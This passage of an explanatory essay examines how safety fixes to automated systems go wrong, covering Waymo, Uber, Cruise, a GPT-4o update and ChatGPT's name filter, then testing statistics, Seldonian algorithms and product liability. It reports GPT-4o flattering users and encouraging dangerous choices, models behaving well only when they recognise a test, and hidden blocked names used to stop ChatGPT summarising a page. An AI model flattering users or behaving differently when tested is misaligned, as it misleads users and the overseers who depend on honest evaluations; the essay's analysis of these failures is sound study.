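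The best-documented of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, involved a human mistake. When a Waymo car is unsure about something, it can send a question to a remote worker. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on a five-lane road in Austin. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car did.

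The November fix made cars stay put for a school bus with active signals, but it could not help once a worker had told the car that it wasn't facing one. That wrong answer is a known step in the incident, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and investigators may still find other steps. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked what role remote workers played and how they or the car decided whether to go on past a stopped bus.

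Some evidence suggests that the cars had more than one fault even before the fix. Waymo tied 12 citations to the behaviour it described, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. Either at least seven of Austin's violations had another cause, or Waymo had not matched them to this one. Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop at all, which is hard to reconcile with a fault that made cars set off again after stopping or slowing. A video from 19 December appears to show a Waymo car slowing, without quite stopping, as an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

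Whether this counts as an incomplete fix depends on how one describes the original failure. If the failure was that cars passed stopped school buses, the fix was incomplete, because they kept doing so. But the fix may have worked perfectly if it was meant to address only cars that set off because their software classified them as blocking the bus, in which case the later violations had other causes. A safety regulator would more naturally use the first description, because a child faces the same danger whatever caused the car to move. Still, an engineer who found and removed one cause can honestly report that the fix worked.

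### A federal query a year later

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date," according to the agency's statement quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query is also meant to find the cause of the later incidents, which nobody has established so far. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

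Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after it was also much longer than the period before. The fix finished rolling out about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software, and the query came almost a year later. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the roughly 33 school weeks after the rollout. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8, or by about two-thirds. These figures are invented because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing.

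Austin's own count doesn't show that most violations came after the fix. Of the 24 violations it had counted by mid-January, 19 dated from before 17 November. NHTSA must therefore have included later incidents or incidents elsewhere, or left out some of the early ones.

Citations are also an incomplete record of violations, because Waymo receives one only if a camera or a police officer records the car and the police then decide to act. Districts without cameras on their buses will miss many violations. The months since March also include the summer holiday. Still, if Waymo's statement about citations is accurate, it suggests the problem had become much rarer by spring, perhaps because of changes Waymo made after November.

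It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Austin issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its school buses, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. But Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver does. The useful figure would be violations per encounter, and in its December letter NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. Pickford does have a point, though, because a fined driver may take more care the next day, while every car in Waymo's fleet can repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software.

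### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The crash is a clear case of a patch meant to reduce false alarms making a real emergency worse.

Uber's self-driving software sometimes detected dangers that weren't there, and engineers worried that the car would brake or swerve violently in response. So they added what Uber called "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over.

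The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but action suppression delayed its response by one second. In the remaining 0.2 seconds, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow. By then it could not avoid hitting her, and Uber had designed it to brake only gently when it could not avoid a collision. It hit her at 39 mph.

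A rough calculation shows what the delay may have cost. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, the car was about 23 metres away when it recognised the emergency. If it had braked hard from that moment, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at

$$\sqrt{19.2^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 23} \approx 6.8 \text{ metres per second},$$

which is about 15 mph. This is somewhat optimistic because brakes take a moment to build up force. But pedestrians usually survive being hit at 15 mph, and their chances are much worse at 39.

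This was a collateral change, since Uber meant the delay for false alarms but it also applied to real emergencies. That was hard to avoid, because Uber would not have needed a delay if the software could immediately tell the two apart.

Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the one-second delay, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The delay was therefore one of several faults. Another was Uber's decision to disable Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. With Volvo's system on, or with an attentive operator, the delay might have done no harm, and Uber might never have discovered how dangerous it was.

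After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests, and let its software brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Removing action suppression and allowing this hard braking presumably brought back some of the false alarms, unless the software had also become better at recognising hazards.

### Cruise's pull-over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, programmed its driverless taxis to pull over after some kinds of collision. This makes sense because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another.

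On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to Cruise's recall report, filed with NHTSA the next month, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after that kind of collision. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software neither identified nor tracked her.

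This was a displaced failure. The rule was meant to keep the car from standing in a traffic lane, but the car did something far worse instead. The rule may have been part of Cruise's original design rather than a patch, but the case is still relevant because a developer could easily add the same rule after complaints about cars blocking the road. In tests with minor collisions, the rule would look like a clear improvement.

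The rule depended on how the car classified the crash, just as the ranking in Waymo's cars depended on detecting whether the bus's signals were on. A human driver who has just run somebody over would normally get out and look before moving the car.

California's motor vehicle regulator said Cruise had initially shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the full video. The regulator suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision like this one. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

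That repair also has a drawback, since a car that stays put more often will block the road more often. The repair is justified under almost any plausible weighing of a traffic jam against a person under a car. But the weighing also has to include the ambulances and fire engines that a stationary car can delay, and nobody seems to have published how often that happens.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had begun to flatter them and agree with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. It praised absurd business ideas and encouraged decisions that looked dangerous, such as stopping medication. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

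The update combined several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

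A small invented example shows how an additional signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' buttons gives the honest reply 5 points and the flattering one 9. If the buttons get a share $w$ of the total weight, the two replies score

$$8(1-w) + 5w = 8 - 3w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6(1-w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.$$

The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below one third. When $w$ is 30%, it scores 7.1 against 6.9 for the other reply, and when $w$ is 40%, it scores 6.8 against 7.2. A modest change in the weight can therefore reverse which reply the training favours, even if the main signal stays the same.

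OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release showed no problem, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model that flatters them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the evaluation and trial results. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that releasing the model was the wrong decision.

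The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This was another collateral change. OpenAI had tried to make the model more responsive to what users wanted, and that also changed how it treated people who were angry, impulsive or mistaken. The update wasn't a safety patch, but a developer can use the same kind of reward signal in one, for example to train a model to reply more kindly to people in distress. That could have a similar side effect.

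The repair was much faster than Waymo's, partly because users could see the problem in their own conversations and partly because OpenAI could go back to a version with known behaviour. A developer can roll back an update without understanding what went wrong, but doing so also removes everything else in the update. If the update had fixed a serious safety problem, OpenAI would have had to choose between keeping the sycophancy and bringing back the original fault.

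### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop when it reached the name, and show an error message. Users soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced several of them to earlier disputes.

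Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had given users the false information that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT had generated a fictitious sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had used European privacy law to ask for the removal of his data. Zittrain, also a law professor, knew of no reason for his name to be on the list. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for each name, so the link to defamation is an inference, though a strong one for Hood and Turley.

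An output filter seems to have blocked the names, since the same model would write them when people used it through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Such a filter is very effective against defamation in ChatGPT, because a chatbot that cannot write "Brian Hood" cannot say that Brian Hood went to prison. But the filter also prevents it from saying that he was a whistleblower, and from helping other people called Brian Hood with a CV or a letter.

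These are collateral changes. Another, which is harder to foresee, is that anyone could use one of the names to stop ChatGPT from processing a text, because the name ended the whole reply. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that "David Mayer" in pale, barely legible letters on an image was enough. A website owner could hide one of the names on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

Google's block on "gorilla" was less disruptive because it only removed a label, and the photo app kept working. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by replacing the name with a blank, or by stopping the model only when it made a claim about one of the men in question. The second option would have needed a classifier to tell one Brian Hood from another, and it would sometimes have let a defamatory sentence through.

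OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Most of the other names still stopped the chatbot then, which suggests that OpenAI considered those blocks worth their side effects. A company may well choose to inconvenience strangers who share a man's name rather than risk a lawsuit from him, because the strangers are unlikely to sue.

### The fixes that nobody reports

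All of these cases reached the news or an official report because something went wrong, so they can't show how often fixes fail. Suppose companies make 1,000 fixes, 50 have serious side effects, and journalists or regulators hear about 5 of those. If 500 had serious side effects and journalists or regulators heard about 1% of them, the public record would still contain 5 failures. Reports of successful fixes, such as the one that taught self-driving cars in Boston to edge past seagulls, are rare because nobody has a reason to write about a car that behaves normally.

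The selection also affects which kinds of failure appear. US carmakers must file a report when they recall a vehicle for a safety defect, and the NTSB publishes detailed reconstructions of the accidents it investigates. Chatbot developers have no comparable duty to explain each faulty update, so the public knows about the GPT-4o reward signals mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them. Failures that people can film or screenshot are also much easier to discover than subtle ones, such as a medical chatbot becoming slightly worse at recommending a visit to the doctor.

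Waymo's school-bus failures can at least be weighed against a measure of its overall safety. The company often says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) supports a figure of about that size. It found 92% fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, which makes the human rate 12.5 times as high. It also found 82% fewer crashes with injuries to cyclists.

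The researchers work for Waymo, but the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* reviewed the study, and it uses crash reports that Waymo has to file with NHTSA. The difference is also so large that if the true human rate were only half the estimate, Waymo's cars would still have about 84% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

The study's data end in January 2025, seven months before the release that made the cars drive past school buses, so it can't show whether that release made them more dangerous. Crash statistics also wouldn't include a car that passes a bus without hitting anybody. Still, 12 citations and no collisions in roughly 18 million miles probably wouldn't change the overall figure much. Waymo's cars were probably safer for pedestrians than human drivers even during the weeks when they stopped for school buses less reliably than they had in the summer.

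## How far can testing show that a fix is safe?

After changing ordinary software, engineers usually rerun the tests that the previous version passed. These regression tests are good at catching changes that break something the developer already knew to check. The developer of a pharmacy chatbot might keep 5,000 questions with agreed answers, including every question that has caused trouble before, and block any update that gets more of them wrong than the previous version did.

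Regression tests find failures only in the situations they cover. A GPT-4o update that flattered users passed OpenAI's release tests because none of them measured flattery. A developer can add tests for situations similar to each known failure, as PatchBench does, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Developers also tend to add tests after incidents, so the tests cover past failures better than future ones.

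Averaging the results can hide damage even in situations on the list. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves this for fine-tuning under a limit on the average loss of safety. Suppose a developer scores how much worse the model has become on each safety prompt, allows an average worsening of 0.05, and considers a worsening of 1 severe. Then 5% of the prompts can get severely worse if the rest stay the same. The share could be higher if the model improved on other prompts. The developer can avoid this by also limiting how many prompts may get severely worse.

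### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Developers can also draw test cases at random from real use, so that nobody has to think of them beforehand. What such a test can prove then depends on the number of cases. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent uses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

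$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 3 million uses without a failure to show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million uses. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million uses. At 10,000 conversations a month, the pharmacy chatbot would take 25 years to reach 3 million.

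The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Asking the same 100 questions 30,000 times each gives 3 million trials, but it reveals very little about any other question.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in a report for RAND, a US research organisation. People died on American roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

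$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death, as the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years.

Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate and similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, which is enough for the approximation to be reasonable. The objection also doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial calculation above.

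Less severe failures are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles. According to Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". That is right for deaths, but 10 million miles without a reported injury would have been strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people.

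Some people can also face a high risk even when the overall rate is low. The safety researcher Phil Koopman makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list. A fleet of autonomous cars could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still be more dangerous to children getting off school buses. Koopman also warns against comparing cars that drive in easy conditions with a human average that includes hard ones.

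### When does old evidence still count?

A bound on the failure rate applies to the version the developer tested. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release of the software that drove past school buses and the end of the repair. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the rule of three would only have shown that the death rate was below 17 per 100 million miles, about 15 times the human rate. A company that updates its software every two months would need a far larger fleet to collect 275 million miles on one version.

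Counting the miles driven by earlier versions would help, but those miles may no longer be relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that reusing them blindly can make a company overconfident, while discarding them wastes information and requires more expensive testing. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited claim about the system and assumes the worst about whatever the claim leaves open.

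A simplified example shows how this works. Engineers want to show that a patched system fails at most once in a million uses. From the old version's record and their knowledge of the patch, they are 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10 million. The worst case is that it fails exactly once in 10 million if they are right, and just over once in a million if they are wrong. The chance of a million uses without a failure is then $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$ if they are right and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ if they are wrong. After a million such uses, their confidence is

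$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.90}{0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.37} \approx 0.96.$$

They needed one million uses instead of three million. If they had started only 50% confident, one million uses would have raised their confidence to 71%, and they would have needed about 3.3 million to reach 95%.

The reduction in testing therefore depends on how well the engineers can justify the 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge can help a great deal when a car's design supports strong expectations of safety, but says that machine learning rules out most established ways to gain assurance. Engineers who have fine-tuned an opaque algorithm may struggle to justify even 50%.

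Testers can also look at the trend across versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software reliability to data on how often human drivers had to take over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, while the company kept updating the software. Steady improvement is some reason to expect the next version to be at least as good, but it can't show whether a particular update has broken something.

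Developers can most easily reuse old evidence when a patch leaves most outputs unchanged, as an output filter does. That evidence still holds for requests the filter doesn't block, so developers need new tests only for the blocked requests and for what happens after a block. They can't reuse old evidence this way after fine-tuning.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

A developer can replay recorded inputs through the original and patched versions and examine only the cases where the outputs differ. If the answers differ for 2,000 of a million logged requests, reviewers can read just those 2,000 pairs. The log supplies the test cases, so nobody has to list them in advance. The developer of the pharmacy chatbot would have found the 99 needless refusals this way. If none of the million answers had changed, then by the rule of three, the patch would affect fewer than about 3 in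 a million similar requests.

Language models make this comparison harder because they usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same version rarely gives the same answer twice. The developer has to switch off the randomness or compare something coarser, such as whether each answer is a refusal.

Replay also works poorly for systems whose actions affect what happens next. If the new driving software would have braked four seconds into a recording, the rest of the recording shows traffic reacting to a car that did not brake. A simulator can continue the scene from there, but only as accurately as it models other road users.

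In shadow operation, the new version receives live inputs and computes what it would do while the old version stays in control. This exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes. A shadow run of Waymo's August 2025 software could have recorded each time the new version would have driven past a stopped school bus while the old one waited. But a run in July would have encountered few school buses, because Austin's schools did not reopen until 19 August. And like replay, shadow operation can't show how other people would have responded to the new version's decisions.

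Model diffing searches for differences between two versions of a model, either in what they do or in their internal activations. Kassem and colleagues' method, for example, was much better at finding lost knowledge than at finding emergent misalignment. If model diffing finds a harmful difference, the developer can confirm it by testing the model, but finding none is weaker evidence because the tools capture only part of what a model computes.

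Searching for the largest internal difference can also exaggerate that difference, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found within single models. The search method seems to cause the exaggeration. Across fourteen models, changing only the search objective removed most of it at the last stage before the output.

### Releasing a fix in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and then either extends the release or restores the old version (a rollback). Suppose a service handles 10 million uses a day and a patch introduces a failure that happens once in a million uses. Releasing the patch to 1% of users for a day covers 100,000 uses, with about a 10% chance that the failure occurs. Releasing it to 10% of users for three days covers 3 million uses and raises the chance to 95%. But if users report only one failure in ten, the developer has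 only a 26% chance of hearing about it.

Staged release is better at limiting harm than at proving safety. In those three days, the patch causes about 3 failures instead of the 30 that a full release would have caused. Staged release works best for failures that appear quickly and prompt complaints. Waymo's August 2025 release took about four weeks to reach most of its fleet, and the first event the company later traced to the fault happened after that. OpenAI first tested its flattering model on a small share of users, who liked it.

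A staged release also allows a direct comparison with users who still have the old version, but small numbers can mislead. Suppose the old version fails 10 times and the new one 5 times over the same number of uses. Even if both versions were equally dangerous, so that each of the 15 failures was as likely to occur in one as in the other, the new version would have 5 or fewer about 15% of the time. With 100 failures against 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

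### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves during a test as it does in ordinary use. A language model may respond differently when a conversation looks artificial, for example because the names are implausible or the question has an exam-like format. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a model whose corrective training consisted of test-like questions may have learned to behave well only on those. The models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions but more when the prompt resembled the original bad data.

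Suppose a model recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3 million trials without a failure, only 300,000 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use therefore rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, running more trials does not lower the bound.

A patch can also make a model better at recognising tests, which can raise its scores without improving its behaviour in ordinary use. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any fix that made the model more likely to recognise a test. Developers can also test on real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test, or monitor a sample of the model's answers after release.

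### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can also build the statistical test into the training procedure, so that the procedure never returns a fix that fails the test. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a general way to do this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's robots froze because their laws required certainty, and that Seldon addressed this by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

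A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. The user defines a measure $g$ of the undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a small probability $\delta$.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to train a candidate that should do its main task well and seems likely to pass the test.
4. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate. The calculation gives too low a bound with probability at most $\delta$.
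5. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

If $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Imagine that the developer of the pharmacy chatbot wants a fix that refuses at most 2% of ordinary questions, with $\delta = 0.05$, and that a candidate refuses 0.5% of the $m$ questions in the second part. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true refusal rate below

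$$0.005 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 questions this is 1.7%, and the algorithm returns the candidate. With 1,000 questions it is 4.4%, and the algorithm returns no solution, even though the candidate may be good.

The second part of the data must stay unused until the test. If the developer keeps adjusting a rejected fix and testing it on the same questions, an unacceptable version will eventually pass by luck. If 20 unacceptable versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

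This kind of test suits opaque algorithms because it doesn't require knowing why the system misbehaves. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the work, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) show that the cause can be hard to find even in a model with two weights. The model predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their CVs. Average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a CV reflects aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate model multiplies the CV score by two-thirds. It therefore predicts an average of 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B, underrating A by a third of a point and overrating B by the same amount.

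The bias comes from the goal of minimising the average squared error, so a patch to the data would not remove it. A developer might blame unbalanced data, biased records, too little data or too simple a model, but none of these is the cause, and the model never sees which group an applicant belongs to.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often made it more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. For 200 trials without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1.5%. But these trials were all simulated, and the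 group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people, according to Stanford News (2019).

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with up to 3 billion weights. A second learned model scored how harmful each reply was, and the final test put an upper bound on the average score. With $\delta = 0.1$, none of 30 training runs on the smallest model returned an unsafe result. Thirty runs can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%, so the experiment barely confirms the guarantee. The researchers also compared their method with an older one that has no final test, running only one trial at each of five limits on harm. Their method met all five limits, while the older one missed the two strictest.

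### What a Seldonian guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the behaviour that the user specified, and Thomas and colleagues state that their method does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. A constraint on dangerous doses would not stop the pharmacy chatbot from recommending an unsafe alternative drug, which is the displaced failure. The user can add a second constraint, but only after thinking of that failure. The measure must also reflect the harm accurately. Chittepu and colleagues' bound applies to an average of scores from a learned model, which may misjudge some replies, and the average can be low even when a few replies are terrible.

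The guarantee also covers only the population that supplied the data. If the developer sampled last winter's conversations, the guarantee does not extend to users in a new country, or to people who have learned to phrase requests to get past the filter. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can degrade when users change their prompts in this way.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unacceptable fix, rather than how often a fix that passed is unacceptable. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidates, of which 900 violate the constraint. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to 45 of the 900 could pass. If all 45 pass, along with half of the 100 good candidates, nearly half of the 95 fixes that reach users violate the constraint. The guarantee still holds, because only 4.5% of the tests returned a bad fix. A developer who has little reason to trust the candidates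 should therefore choose a much smaller $\delta$.

When the algorithm finds no solution, the developer can keep the existing system, which counts as a safe outcome in the mathematics. This is questionable for a patch, because the existing system has the failure that prompted the patch. If a chatbot is giving people dangerous doses, keeping it while the developer collects more data may do more harm than releasing a fix with an uncertain refusal rate. The developer may do better to restrict or withdraw the system temporarily.

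A Seldonian algorithm also has to produce the solution itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it cannot regulate a model someone else has already trained. A hospital that buys a chatbot could still run the final test on each update, but if an update failed, the hospital would have to ask the supplier for another.

### Rebuilding the system from a readable model

If a system is simple enough, a developer can check every possible input and needs no statistical bound. The three-rule model that Rudin compares with COMPAS predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Ages from 18 to 80, two sexes and up to 20 prior offences give 2,646 possible inputs, and a computer can compare the old and new versions of the model on all of them almost instantly.

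Suppose a court forbids the model to use sex, and the developer deletes the word "men" from the first rule. The comparison shows that the predictions change only for women aged 18 to 20 with three or fewer prior offences, all of whom the model now predicts will be rearrested. The developer can see this side effect before release and look for a better fix, such as deleting the whole rule. The developer would still need data to find out how many of those women would really be rearrested.

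A readable model can also reveal faults that tests on held-out data would miss. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment. If the held-out images come from the same hospitals, they contain the same word, so the network does well on them for the wrong reason. Models with fewer inputs also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

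Rudin acknowledges several obstacles to rebuilding. Finding the best short model is computationally hard in general, although her group's program found the three rules in under a minute. Many organisations have nobody trained to build such a model. A company that charges for each prediction would also have trouble charging for three rules that anyone can apply by hand. She considers a ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker regulation would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

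The strength of her case depends on the task. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a fully opaque model, but her applications are mostly in areas such as criminal justice, healthcare and energy reliability. Replacing a good pedestrian detector with a readable one that misses more pedestrians would make a driverless car more dangerous. Her proposed ban would not require that, because it applies only where the readable model is equally good.

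Rebuilding is also a much bigger change than a patch. The new system starts without the old one's record of use, which matters little for three rules that a developer can check on past cases but a great deal for a car. Even if the two systems are equally accurate, they can treat the same person differently. Two models that each predict correctly for 70% of defendants can disagree about as many as 60% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. A court that replaced one with the other could change the outcome for more than half of the defendants without improving accuracy.

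## Can a plaintiff prove that a fix would have made the product safer?

When a product injures someone, a US court often has to compare it with a different version that the manufacturer could have sold. For an opaque algorithm, that version may be the same system with a patch that nobody built. The plaintiff then has to predict the patch's side effects, which even the developer, with the model and all its logs, could not fully predict.

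### Design defects and alternative designs

US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, since it departs from its intended design. A product that lacks a warning about a hidden danger has a warning defect. A product has a design defect if the intended design is itself dangerous, and a missing safeguard in a chatbot is usually this kind of defect.

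*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how the test for design defects changed. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an unofficial but influential summary of US law, made manufacturers liable for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, even if they had taken all reasonable care. This test worked better for exploding bottles than for the designs of complicated machines. Courts moved towards a risk-utility test for designs, which weighs a design's benefits against its dangers.

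The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, is more demanding. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff must prove that the foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and that leaving out that design made the product not reasonably safe (quoted in Purvis, 2014, *Alternative approaches to alternative design*).

Comment f, an official note to the section, adds an important limit for patches. An alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury does not suffice if it would also have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. A commentary on the new Restatement, *Restatement Third, Torts*, justifies this limit on the ground that consumers cannot reasonably expect a design that avoids one injury by creating equal or greater risks for other users.

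The test under comment f is therefore close to whether the patch would have improved overall safety. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions quote a similar question from the comment, whether the manufacturer's decision to leave out the proposed feature was "on balance, right or wrong". They add that a better alternative does not automatically make the chosen design defective, so a plaintiff can prove that the alternative was better and still lose.

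Scholars dispute how many states follow section 2(b). Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted the alternative-design requirement, though most use some form of risk-utility test. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, call the requirement the majority position, but they drafted it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a court that weighs risks against benefits will usually ask what else the manufacturer could have done. In Minnesota, the plaintiff does not initially have to prove that a feasible alternative existed, according to Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*.

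Some states also still use the older consumer-expectations test, although about half have dropped or restricted it (Clune 2024, *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*). Under that test, a jury could find a chatbot defective without any evidence about patches, on the ground that no parent expects a homework helper to discuss methods of suicide.

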